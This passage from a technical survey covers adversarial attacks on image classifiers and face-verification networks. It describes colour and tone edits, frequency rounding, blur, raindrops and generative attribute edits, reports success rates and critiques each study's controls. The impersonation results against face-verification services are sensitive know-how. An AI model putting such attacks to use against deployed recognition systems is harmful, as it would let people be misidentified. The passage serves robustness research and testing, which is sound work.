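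That difference also behaves like noise. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the log version fooled ResNet-50 on 33% of pictures, compared with 40% for an iterated form of FGSM. Only 17% of its pictures fooled ResNet-18. This version is better described as noise on a filtered picture than as an enhancement.

The detail filter gives better evidence that enhancement itself can fool a model. The plain version fooled ResNet-50 on 29% of pictures, and a stronger, linear version fooled it on 51% without any search for weaknesses. FilterFool's detail version transferred to ResNet-18 on 41% of pictures and still fooled ResNet-50 on 54% after the same compression. Some of that success probably comes from the sharpening and the rest from the hidden pattern. Running the plain filter at the same strength is a control that takes little compute, and an attack's success rate shows little about the effect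 of enhancement without it.

### Changing light with a tone curve

A tone curve, which gives every lightness value a new one, leaves much less room for hidden noise. Pixels that start out equally light stay equally light, so the attack can't draw a pattern of its own. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, built a lightness attack on this idea. Their curve consists of T = 64 straight pieces with slopes θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>T</sub>. A lightness x between 0 and 1 that falls in piece t becomes

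$$F(x) = \frac{\theta_1+\dots+\theta_{t-1}+\theta_t\,(Tx-t+1)}{\theta_1+\dots+\theta_T}$$

The top line adds the rise over all earlier pieces to the rise so far within piece t, and the division makes the curve end at 1. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the 64 slopes.

If every slope is positive, the curve is monotonic. It always rises, so the lighter of two pixels stays lighter. Photo enhancement normally follows this rule. A negative slope reverses part of the scale, so some dark areas end up brighter than areas that used to be lighter. The researchers tested how much the rule hinders the attacker, using ResNet-50 as the target and VGG19, another convolutional network, to measure transfer. A lower LPIPS means the picture is closer to the original.

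| Version of the attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Transfer to VGG19 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic curve | 84.33% | 24.37% | 0.072 |
| Monotonic, within the picture's own lightness range | 73.69% | 14.94% | 0.041 |
| Reversals allowed | 94.24% | 29.63% | 0.080 |
| Reversals and random starting slopes | 99.04% | 63.98% | 0.195 |
| Final version | 97.53% | 44.08% | 0.124 |

Keeping the curve monotonic weakens the attack by about ten percentage points. The final version lets the curve reverse direction and starts from random slopes, but it stays within the picture's original lightness range. It also penalizes slopes near zero, because a flat section of the curve would merge different tones into one patch.

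For ordinary brightness and contrast adjustments, the relevant ALA figure is therefore 84% or 74%, not 98%. Both lower figures are still high for edits that add no detail, change no colour and keep the order of light and dark. But even a monotonic curve is an enhancement only in a loose sense, since it can raise contrast in the shadows while reducing it in the highlights.

Because the curve describes lighting, Huang and colleagues also tried to reproduce it with real lamps. They photographed 50 objects, computed an attack for each with a simpler curve of 16 pieces, and rearranged the lights until the scene resembled the altered picture. The new photographs fooled ResNet-50 in 80% of cases. The researchers describe no control with arbitrary lighting, so it's hard to tell how much the computed curve contributed.

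### Changing colour

Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation attack shifts the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another. It leaves brightness unchanged, which preserves the shapes in the picture, and tries up to 1,000 combinations until the label changes. An attacker needs only the classifier's output. But the shifts don't depend on what the picture shows, so they can produce unrealistic colours, such as green skin.

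*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) uses a second network to divide the picture into regions and sets a colour rule for each. People keep their original colours, vegetation stays between green and yellow, and sky and water stay between green and blue. Everything else may take any colour. The attack tries random colours within these rules and allows larger changes with each attempt. On ImageNet it fooled ResNet-50 on 92% of pictures, against 95% for a version without the rules, so the rules reduced its success rate only slightly.

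ColorFool also succeeded on 99.9% of pictures against a CIFAR-10 network trained on iterated FGSM examples with an extra defensive loss, while the success rate of iterated FGSM itself dropped to 50%. The defence against small pixel changes had not protected the network from large colour changes, and training against those directly is a separate task.

*Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) replaces the random trials with a gradient search. Its attack, ACE, optimizes a colour filter much like ALA's tone curve, with straight pieces for each of the red, green and blue channels. Pixels with similar colours share a setting, which the paper says makes the change smooth. With 64 pieces per channel, the attack adjusts 192 numbers. A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), argues that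 the filter's parameters can define what the attacker may do. This suits a tester who wants to state limits in units of colour instead of pixel norms.

The clearest evidence that colour filters can fool a model without hidden noise comes from an attack that applies the same edit to every picture, so the edit can't contain noise fitted to each one. In *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021) imitated five Instagram filters. They chose the filters' order and settings on 200 CIFAR-10 pictures with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. On 9,800 other pictures, the best sequence changed the model's label 64% of the time, and feature squeezing flagged only about 3% of the successful attacks. However, the target was a small network reading 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and some of the filters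 reduce saturation, so the sequence mixes enhancement with degradation.

### Comparing the attacks and their faults

Huang and colleagues ran most of these attacks on the same ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-50 as the target. They also listed the visible faults of rival attacks. Although they were judging competitors, the faults they listed match how each attack works.

| Attack | Success | Transfer to VGG19 | LPIPS | Typical visible fault |
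|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 2/255 | 92.87% | 4.77% | 0.005 | Hardly any |
| EdgeFool | 99.27% | 34.05% | 0.127 | Odd outlines |
| FilterFool | 100.00% | 43.78% | 0.111 | An obviously processed look |
| ColorFool | 90.64% | 31.45% | 0.208 | Two colours in one object |
| ACE | 96.80% | 61.67% | 0.297 | Purple rivers, green skies |
| ALA | 97.53% | 44.08% | 0.124 | Overexposure, if the limits fail |

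EdgeFool's odd outlines are probably halos. If the smooth version blurs across a strong edge, part of the edge ends up in the detail, and strengthening the detail makes the bright side of the edge brighter and the dark side darker. ColorFool's fault depends on the region-finding network. If the network splits the sea into two regions, the sea may come out in two colours.

Attacks transfer better to other networks when they change the picture more. ACE transfers best and alters pictures most, and the different versions of ALA follow a similar pattern. Comparing how well two attacks transfer therefore means little unless they change the picture by similar amounts. Transfer also depends on which network the attack was made against. In the FilterFool tests, EdgeFool pictures made against ResNet-50 fooled AlexNet 51% of the time, but those made against AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 only 27% of the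 time. An edit that works on one network and almost no other has probably exploited a quirk of that network.

Which attack to use depends on the purpose of the test. ColorFool and the hue shift suit a tester who sees only the model's outputs. FilterFool finds the most errors but took Huang and colleagues more than 100 hours, compared with about five for ALA. For a test of ordinary photo editing, a monotonic tone curve or a plain filter is better because its success is easiest to explain.

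The success rates date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly concern convolutional networks, so they are not estimates for current models. Some evidence suggests that related edits work on stronger models. The runner-up in the 2021 TianChi contest strengthened or weakened individual spatial frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make up a picture. It had a 76% success rate in the second stage, where Chen and colleagues report that the target models included a large vision transformer, a newer design that reads a picture as a series of patches. The recolouring attack that Fazlija and colleagues tested in 2025 also fooled its adversarially trained target on most images.

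### Whether people notice

Most of these edits are plainly visible next to the original. Huang and colleagues argue that they can still go unnoticed, because a viewer normally has no original to compare with and people accept a wide range of lighting as natural. Someone who sees a dark photograph of a cup, for example, has no reason to think it was ever brighter.

The reply holds better for moderate changes of light than for colour, because people can see that a purple river is strange without seeing the original. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, people rated pictures without seeing the originals and still recognized the recoloured ones as modified. Automated scores can fail to reflect this at all. On one such score, ColorFool's ImageNet pictures did slightly better than the untouched photographs.

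The usual human tests don't show whether pictures altered by enhancement attacks look natural on their own. The TianChi judges had the originals beside them, which favours small changes. The winning team calculated that its norm-bounded noise averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality, against 2.3 for the runner-up's frequency edits. For FilterFool, 33 people compared adversarial pictures with pictures that had only been filtered, for seven seconds each, and saw no difference in 83% of answers. That shows how well the attack hides inside a filter, but not whether people would think the picture was unedited. A direct test would ask people to judge EdgeFool or ALA pictures without a comparison picture, mixed with ordinary photographs edited for looks.

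## Removing detail and sharpness from the picture

An attack can also remove detail by blurring a picture or storing it more coarsely. Camera motion, dirty lenses and file compression also remove detail from ordinary pictures. A tester therefore has to find out whether a model failed because the attack removed detail the model relied on or because the picture was poor overall.

### Rounding frequencies with AdvDrop

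Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, based their attack on the method that JPEG files use to save space:

1. The attack cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, rewrites each block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern, from the block's average brightness to its finest texture.
3. The attack rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. Larger steps discard more information.
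4. The inverse transform turns the rounded coefficients back into pixels.

The transform itself loses nothing, so all the loss comes from the rounding. JPEG takes its step sizes from a table designed around human vision. AdvDrop starts with every step at 1 and searches for a table q that makes the classifier err:

$$x' = D^{-1}\big(Q(D(x), q)\big), \qquad \|q-1\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

Here D is the DCT and Q does the rounding. The limit ε applies to the step sizes, not to the pixels. Rounding is a staircase function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack therefore replaces it with a smooth curve and steepens the curve until it nearly matches the staircase.

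An invented block of four pixels shows why the choice of rounding steps matters. Its values are 143 and 111 in the top row and 123 and 103 in the bottom row. The transform gives a brightness coefficient of 240 and three detail coefficients: 26 for left-right contrast, 14 for top-bottom contrast and 6 for diagonal contrast. Suppose a classifier labels the block "fur" when the three detail coefficients total more than 35, and the attack can round each one in steps of 10 or 20.

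| Rounding steps | Left–right | Top–bottom | Diagonal | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 14 | 6 | 46 | fur |
| 10 for all | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | fur |
| 20 for all | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | fur |
| 20, 10 and 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | not fur |

Only the mixed table changes the answer. It turns the pixels into 135, 115, 125 and 105, an L2 change of 9.4. Rounding everything in steps of 20 makes a larger L2 change, 10.4, but the answer stays the same.

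In the example, rounding in steps of 10 also raises two of the coefficients, so AdvDrop can strengthen some patterns while it discards information. At the loosest limit, the picture files shrank by 36% on average, so the overall effect was a loss of information.

Duan and colleagues used AdvDrop to attack ResNet-50 with 2,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. With ε at 20, the untargeted attack succeeded on 98.55% of them and the targeted attack on 97.20%. With ε at 100, the rates were 100% and 99.95%. Targeted attacks needed up to 500 updates instead of 50. AdvDrop removed mostly fine texture, and not always from the regions the network seemed to focus on. In a picture of a penguin, a heat map showed the network's attention on the head, but AdvDrop removed most of the detail from the body.

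### Is removal harder to defend against?

Duan and colleagues argue that a defence that cleans up a picture can erase an added pattern but cannot restore missing detail. The table gives attack success rates under five defences. Pixel deflection swaps some pixels for their neighbours and then smooths the result.

| Attack | 3×3 median | 6 bits per colour | JPEG, quality 30 | Pixel deflection | Adversarially trained network |
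|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 90.65% | 70.50% | 62.50% | 85.10% | 41.60% |
| PGD, L2 | 90.3% | 62.8% | 27.6% | 64.1% | 43.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 88.80% | 26.00% | 21.70% | 12.60% | 43.00% |
| AdvDrop | 95.35% | 82.60% | 80.00% | 95.65% | 44.50% |

AdvDrop has the highest rate in every column, but it ran at its loosest limit, while the L∞ attacks had a limit of 4, presumably on a scale of 255. Two of the columns are weak evidence about the attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack makes tiny changes but still succeeds 89% of the time after a median filter, so the filter itself probably causes some of the errors. All the attacks score about the same on the adversarially trained network, which probably misclassifies many of these photographs without any attack. The test needs a row for untouched pictures to measure these errors.

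The JPEG result is stronger evidence, since compression recovered fewer than 30% of AdvDrop's pictures at every quality setting. But JPEG is an easy defence for AdvDrop to survive, because both round the same kind of coefficients in blocks of the same size.

A defence that redraws missing detail may do better. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the picture, then uses a generative model to remove the noise and fill in detail typical of real photographs. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested this against attacks that rescale frequencies, shift their phase or change pixels. It restored much of the accuracy of three ImageNet networks but lowered their accuracy on clean pictures by 5.6% to 8.6% on average. They did not test AdvDrop, and their attacks were designed against the classifier alone. This can matter a great deal,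 since *ADBM* (2024) reports that an attack designed around an earlier purifier, DiffPure, cut DiffPure's measured robustness from 71.29% to 45.83%.

### Dropping one class and adding another

AdvDrop works mainly by taking information out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks*, describe AdvINN, which removes information about the true class and adds information about a target class in one operation. It uses an invertible network, meaning one that can run backwards to recover its inputs exactly. The inputs are the original picture x and a target image. The outputs are the adversarial picture x′ and a residual image, which collects whatever leaves the original:

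$$x' = x - \sigma + \delta, \qquad x_{\text{residual}} = x_{\text{target}} + \sigma - \delta$$

The attack drops information σ from the original image and adds information δ from a target image. A wavelet transform first separates coarse structure from fine detail in both images. The attack then adjusts its network's weights for each picture, with a heavier penalty on changes to the coarse structure. The target image can be a photograph that strongly represents the target class, a ready-made adversarial pattern, or a grey image that the attack improves using the classifier's gradient. Starting from the grey image gave the least visible changes.

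On all 1,000 ImageNet pictures tested, AdvINN and AdvDrop both made the classifier output the label it had originally ranked least likely. AdvINN's pictures stayed closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.012 against 0.064 for AdvDrop. Both attacks had a nominal limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, but AdvDrop's largest pixel change was 0.07. AdvDrop did worse on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in 100 classes, with a success rate of 90.7% and an LPIPS of 0.25. One 8-by-8 block covers a sixteenth of such a picture, so coarse rounding is easy to notice.

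To see what the attack removed, Chen and colleagues replaced the target image with a blank one, so that the attack should have nothing to add. One version of a goldfinch image altered to be classified as face powder had lost features of the bird's head, chest and tail. This shows where the attack removed features but not how much their removal contributed to the misclassification. The test also doesn't fully separate removal from addition, because the adjusted weights could store a pattern of the target class and add it without the target image.

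A version of AdvINN that combines the picture directly with the learned target image comes closest to addition alone. It needed fewer iterations than the full AdvINN (272 instead of 321), but its L2 change was much larger (39.6 instead of 2.7). Exchanging information therefore seems to make the attack less visible but not easier, although this version also lacked the wavelet step. AdvDrop shows that removing information can be enough to make a classifier output a chosen label, but Chen and colleagues note that it hardly raises the classifier's confidence in that label.

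Neither attack has a separate success rate for each of its halves. A tester could get these rates by restoring σ in one copy of a finished picture, removing δ from another, and recording the logits of both classes for each copy.

### Motion blur

A camera produces motion blur when it collects light while the object or the camera moves. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, imitate this with an attack called ABBA. A separate network finds the main object, and the attack makes N copies of the picture in which the object and the background each move a little further. It then combines the copies:

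$$x' = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i\, x^{(i)}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i = 1$$

The attack uses the classifier's gradient to tune the distances and the weights k. It applies one set of weights to the object and another to the background, which keeps the result looking like movement. Giving every pixel its own weights raised the success rate on the Inception-v3 network from 65.6% to 89.2%, but made the pictures look noisy.

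Guo and colleagues also ran a control that searched for the worst movement in the same way but kept all the weights equal, as in steady motion. Its success rate was 36.4%, against 65.3% for the full attack in the same test. The uneven weights, which steady motion would not produce, therefore account for almost half of the attack's success. Gaussian and out-of-focus blur, applied without any search, fooled the network on 34.7% and 30.0% of pictures. These blurs had the same nominal size as the attack, but that size measures something different for each kind of blur.

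A version with equal weights also worked in a driving simulator, where the camera photographed parked cars while following the computed path. The pictures fooled Inception-v3 in 85.3% of cases, but fooled three other networks only 10% to 15% of the time. A few photographs taken with a moving phone also fooled Inception-v3, but that test was preliminary.

Training against pixel noise did not protect networks from ABBA's blur. Pictures made with a momentum version of FGSM on Inception-v3 fooled three ordinary networks 46% to 48% of the time and three adversarially trained ones 10% to 21%. ABBA's pictures fooled the ordinary networks 30% to 34% of the time and the trained ones 41% to 49%. *Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) cites earlier evidence that adversarially trained models resist high-frequency changes better than low-frequency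 ones. Strong blur alters broad shapes as well as fine texture, which may explain why ABBA fooled the trained networks more often.

A standard deblurring network cut ABBA's success rate from 65.3% to 31.4%. Retraining the network on pictures produced by ABBA cut the rate further, to 22.9%, but made the network worse at removing steady motion blur, whose success rate rose from 15.2% to 26.4%.

Guo and colleagues also trained a classifier on ImageNet with 200,000 ABBA pictures added. Its error on a standard motion-blur test was 53.2%, compared with 73.0% for a classifier trained on clean pictures. This comparison does not show whether training on adversarial blur helps more than training on ordinary blur.

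### Raindrops on the lens

In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) sprayed water on a sheet of glass in front of a camera, then filmed test pictures on a screen for five seconds each while moving the glass at random. They counted an attack as successful if at least one frame fooled the classifier. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 92% of ImageNet-style pictures, 54% of Chinese road signs and 59% of German road signs.

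These rates count videos in which at least one frame caused an error, so they don't give the chance that a single rainy photograph will fool the model. Each video has 150 frames at 30 frames per second. If every frame independently had a 1% chance of causing an error, 78% of the videos would contain one. Frames from the same video resemble one another, so their errors are not independent, but the share of all frames that caused an error would still be more useful. Filming through dry glass would also show how many errors came from photographing a screen.

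Real raindrop pictures are slow to collect, so Liu and colleagues trained a generative network to produce them. Their digital attack, AdvRD, adjusts the generator's input until the drops fool the classifier. They then retrained each classifier with AdvRD drops on half of its training pictures.

| Pictures | Physical success before | Physical success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
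|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-style | 92% | 69% | 76.13% | 73.37% |
| Chinese road signs | 54% | 27% | 98.11% | 99.67% |
| German road signs | 59% | 37% | 97.52% | 98.99% |

The protection carried over from drawn raindrops to real water, which matters more than protection against the generator's own pictures. But it was far from complete, and the success rate of attacks using digital drops fell more steeply, for example from 72.6% to 18.2% on the Chinese signs.

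Raindrops may not count as degradation. Liu and colleagues note that the objects remained complete and clear, and suspect that the drops mislead the network by drawing its attention elsewhere. A drop hides some detail, but it also adds an outline and a distorted image of the scene.

### Compression before the attack

Messaging services and social media usually compress a picture before a classifier sees it. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who alters the picture after that compression. For JPEG, their "compressed representation" is the decoded picture, so the attack still changes pixels, but in a picture that has already lost detail.

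They argue that compression shrinks the margin, the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit. When the margin is smaller, a smaller change can usually cause an error. They sampled a grid of altered versions around each of 100 correctly classified pictures. Stronger compression lowered the average margin and the share of versions that kept the correct label. They also offer a proof, but it uses a limit on how fast the scores can change. Such a limit guarantees a minimum safe distance from an error, while their claim needs a maximum, so the measured margins are better evidence.

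The tests cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with ResNets and vision transformers. The clearest comparison at equal limits gives the accuracy that a ResNet-18 kept on CIFAR-100:

| L∞ limit | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% | 28.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

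Compressing the images first strengthened the attacks by only a few percentage points. Other figures in the paper are harder to rely on. Accuracy after FGSM at a limit of 0.03 is 23.4% in the text but 10.03% in the main CIFAR-100 table. In that table, compression even weakened PGD against ResNet-18, which kept 4.73% accuracy with compression and 0.01% without it. On ImageNet, a large vision transformer kept 48.21% accuracy after plain FGSM and 33.63% when JPEG came first, but the two attacks may have had different limits, since the listed defaults are 0.01 for plain FGSM and 0.02 for the version with JPEG.

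Six adversarially trained networks also lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, adding JPEG before PGD cost them a further 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points.

Even at equal limits, the comparison favours the attack on compressed pictures, because the limit doesn't count the changes that compression made. On ImageNet, JPEG compression at quality 25 alone cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.10% to 66.29%. A fairer test would count only pictures that the model still classified correctly after compression.

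The order of compression and attack had a much larger effect. When Evans and colleagues compressed the pictures after an FGSM attack, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 23.38% to 45.86%. Compression can therefore help a defender when applied after the attack but hurt when applied before it, so a test should apply the attack at the stage where a real attacker could act.

### Targeted removal or a poor picture?

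The same defence can have different effects on enhancement and degradation attacks because degradation leaves less detail for later processing steps to use. Enhancement keeps the original detail but exaggerates it, and sometimes adds a pattern, as EdgeFool can.

| Defence | Against enhancement | Against selective degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Removes some added texture, but not a change of colour or light | Cannot restore detail and may remove more |
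| JPEG after the attack | Weakens hidden patterns more than plain sharpening | Recovers few AdvDrop pictures |
| Deblurring | Has no missing sharpness to restore | Helps against blur, but depends on the blur used in training |

To tell whether an attack works by removing specific detail or just by lowering picture quality, a tester needs a control that degrades the same pictures by the same amount without using the classifier. The control should remove about as much from each frequency band as the attack did, because some frequencies affect accuracy far more than others and matching only the total L2 change would miss this. When Duan and colleagues removed the low frequencies from their photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 30%, but it was 86.5% when they removed the high frequencies.

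For AdvDrop, the tester could shuffle the tuned step sizes among neighbouring frequencies and keep the versions that remove a similar amount of detail. For the blur control, the tester would keep the same length and equal weights but choose a random direction. For raindrops, the tester would put the same number of drops, of the same size, in random places.

Duan and colleagues tried ordinary rounding in place of their smooth curve, and the success rate fell to 5%. That is not a matched control, because ordinary rounding gives the search no useful gradient, and the step sizes probably stayed close to 1. The steady-motion test by Guo and colleagues is closer to a matched control, but they still searched for the worst movement.

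Suppose a removal attack fools a model on 900 of 1,000 pictures. If random degradation of matched strength fools it on 150, most of the damage comes from choosing what to remove. If random degradation fools it on 800, the model mainly has trouble with poor pictures, and it makes sense to start by training on ordinary blur and compression. The control must also get as many tries as the attack, so if the attack keeps the worst of 50 versions, the control must keep the worst of 50 random ones. People should check that both sets still show the original object.

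## Editing nameable attributes with a generative model

A generative model trained on labelled faces can make a face smile or add eyeglasses, edits that can't be made with simple formulas like those for blur and rounding. The tester adjusts one number for each attribute, so an attack can search over a handful of numbers instead of 150,000 pixel values.

### How the controls work

The face generators in these attacks have two parts. An encoder E compresses the picture x into a code, and a decoder D redraws the picture from that code and a list a of attribute values:

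$$G(x, a) = D\big(E(x), a\big)$$

Given a picture and its original attribute values, the generative model should reproduce the picture. Raising the smile value should add a smile and change nothing else.

Training has to stop the decoder from getting the attributes from the code and ignoring the attribute list. Fader Networks train a second network to predict the attributes from the code, and train the encoder to make that prediction impossible. AttGAN drops this requirement as too strict. It uses a classifier to check that the redrawn face has the requested attributes, and a reconstruction loss to preserve everything else.

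To attack a classifier, the tester feeds it the generator's output and keeps the weights of both networks fixed. The tester backpropagates the classifier's loss through both networks to the attribute values, changes those values to raise the loss, generates a new image and repeats.

If the classifier then errs, the named attribute is only one possible cause. Each of the others needs its own check.

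| Other possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The generator copies the picture imperfectly | Redraw the picture with its original attribute values |
| Almost any edit of this size confuses the classifier | Make random edits of equal size, with as many tries as the attack had |
| The control also changes other attributes | Compare the other attributes before and after, using people or separate attribute classifiers |
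| The search has hidden a noise-like pattern in the edit | Make the plain edit at the same strength, without the search |

### Searching over attribute values

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female. It was trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 labelled faces. They let attribute values range from −3 to 3 in Fader Networks and from −1 to 1 in AttGAN. As a control, they made ten random edits to each picture and kept the one with the highest loss. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on 500 test pictures after editing.

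| Generator | Attributes | After the search | After the worst of 10 random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Three Fader Networks in a row | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
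| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

For the single Fader Networks, the choice of attribute values clearly matters. Random edits pass through the same generator but do little harm, so poor redrawing can't explain most of the errors. The evidence is weaker for three networks applied in sequence, because each adds copying error and the pictures become blurred.

With five AttGAN attributes, ten random edits lowered the classifier's accuracy far more than the search did, so the 70.4% figure overstates its robustness. Joshi and colleagues infer from the random edits that the classifier tolerates the generators' copying errors, but the AttGAN figures don't support this. Running the pictures through AttGAN with no edit would show how much of the drop comes from AttGAN itself.

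Searching over several attributes at once usually did more harm than searching over one. A bound that they derive for a much simpler case, a linear classifier with two round clusters of data, suggests why. If m is the distance from a cluster's centre to the decision boundary, σ the spread of the cluster, k the number of attributes and ε the L∞ limit, the error rate β under attack satisfies

$$\beta \le \exp\left(-\frac{(m - k c\,\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

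as long as m is at least kcε. The constant c depends on the classifier's weights and on how the attributes change the picture. With m = 4, σ = 1 and cε = 0.5, the bound is 0.2% for one attribute and 61% for six. It limits how often the attack can succeed, but it doesn't show that the attack will succeed that often.

The same paper compares attribute edits with pixel attacks, giving the pixel attacks an L∞ limit of 1.74, the largest change that the best multi-attribute edit made to any pixel value. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the limit allows each value to change by up to 87% of the full range. PGD left the classifier with 26.2% accuracy, compared with 1% for the multi-attribute search. PGD should have done better with such a loose limit, so it was probably poorly tuned. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to zero.

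Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate. For example, if most of the people with eyeglasses in the training pictures are old, the generator may add wrinkles along with the eyeglasses. A tester can measure the apparent age of the edited face, use the age control to restore the original age, and run the classifier again. If the error disappears, the eyeglasses alone did not cause it. People also need to check that the label is still correct, since a new nose shape or skin tone could change whether they see a man or a woman.

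### Blending two versions of a face

Face verification decides whether two photographs show the same person. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts the pair if the two embeddings are closer than a threshold. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, tried to make such networks accept one person's photograph as someone else's. Their attack, which is not the hue and saturation shift of the same name, has four steps:

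1. A generator called StarGAN redraws the face with its own attributes, and the attack saves the activity of a middle layer, f.
2. StarGAN redraws the face with one attribute switched, such as an open mouth, and the attack saves the same layer's activity, f<sub>new</sub>.
3. The attack blends the two sets of activity, and the rest of StarGAN turns the blend into a picture.
4. The attack adjusts the blend until the picture's embedding is close enough to the target person's.

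The blend is

$$f^* = \beta \odot f + (1-\beta) \odot f_{\text{new}}$$

Here β contains a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every entry in the layer, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. A penalty on differences between neighbouring weights keeps the blend smooth.

The tests covered 1,280 people, 17 attributes and four ResNets. Qiu and colleagues also tested the intermediate pictures, which shows where the attack's success comes from. The figures below are for a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people, and each range spans the results for the four networks.

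| Picture | Accepted as the target person |
|---|---|
| Redrawn with no edit | 0–0.23% |
| Best of the 17 plain attribute edits | 0.08–0.31% |
| Attribute edit with its strength tuned by the attack | 0.08–0.31% |
| Blend with separate weights, average over attributes | 98.98–99.99% |

Opening the mouth or changing the hair colour, by any amount, almost never made one person pass for another. The attack succeeded because it could choose each weight separately. In a version for street scenes, the blended layer has 16 × 16 × 1,024 entries, or about 262,000 weights, which is more than the 197,000 pixel values in the picture. The named attribute limits what the attack can change, but the search still has nearly as much freedom as a search over pixels.

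Impersonation is also hard to achieve with a plain edit. These results don't measure how often a new hair colour would stop the network from recognizing the same person, which is a more natural test of robustness to attributes.

At a stricter threshold, which wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs, the average success rate fell to between 77% and 96%. Edits to the mouth or eyebrows worked less often than edits to skin or hair colour. The researchers conclude that the networks handle changes in local shape better than changes in colour. Another explanation is that a skin edit alters the whole face, so there is a larger area where blending can hide a pattern that fools the network.

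Qiu and colleagues also sent their pictures to two online verification services without querying them first. At the looser threshold, Face++ accepted 67.69% of the pictures and AliYun accepted 36.50%. The rates were 47.45% and 20.00% for pictures with a plain attribute edit followed by Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack, so the blend does more than add ordinary noise to an edited face.

These transfer rates depend on the threshold. Pictures tuned to pass the strict threshold on a ResNet-101 fooled three other networks 84% to 89% of the time at the looser threshold. When all the networks used the strict threshold, pictures made for one network fooled another at most 0.5% of the time.

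Adversarial training against pixel changes gave little protection against SemanticAdv. A network trained this way had 46.7% accuracy under PGD but only 10% under SemanticAdv. When people briefly saw an altered face and its original, they chose the altered face as the more reasonable-looking in 39% of trials for SemanticAdv and 30% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

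The attack also works on models that output more than a single label. It can shift the points that a landmark detector places on a face. In a street scene, adding a car made a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, miss a pedestrian. The street results are individual examples without a success rate, and adding a car changes the scene rather than an attribute of the pedestrian.

### Scoring a model's sensitivity to each attribute

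A success rate doesn't show which attributes a model is sensitive to. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, try to measure this from the path of the attack. Their method, SIA, gives AttGAN 15 attributes and applies PGD to their values. It also alters the pixels that go into the generator at each step. After T steps on each of N images, the sensitivity score is the average absolute change in each attribute:

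$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \left|a_T^{(p)} - a_1^{(p)}\right|$$

An invented example with three images and two attributes shows the calculation.

| Image | Smile, start to end | Absolute change | Age, start to end | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | | 0.1 |

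The score is 0.4 for smile and 0.1 for age, but it doesn't show that the attack strengthened the smile in two images and weakened it in the third. Averaging the increases and decreases separately would show the direction of the change.

The score is also a poor measure of how much each attribute matters. Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, a control with a tiny effect on the loss moves as far per step as one with a large effect. An attribute therefore scores high if its gradient keeps the same sign and its value has room to move. A more direct measure would be how far the correct logit's lead falls when each attribute is changed by a fixed amount.

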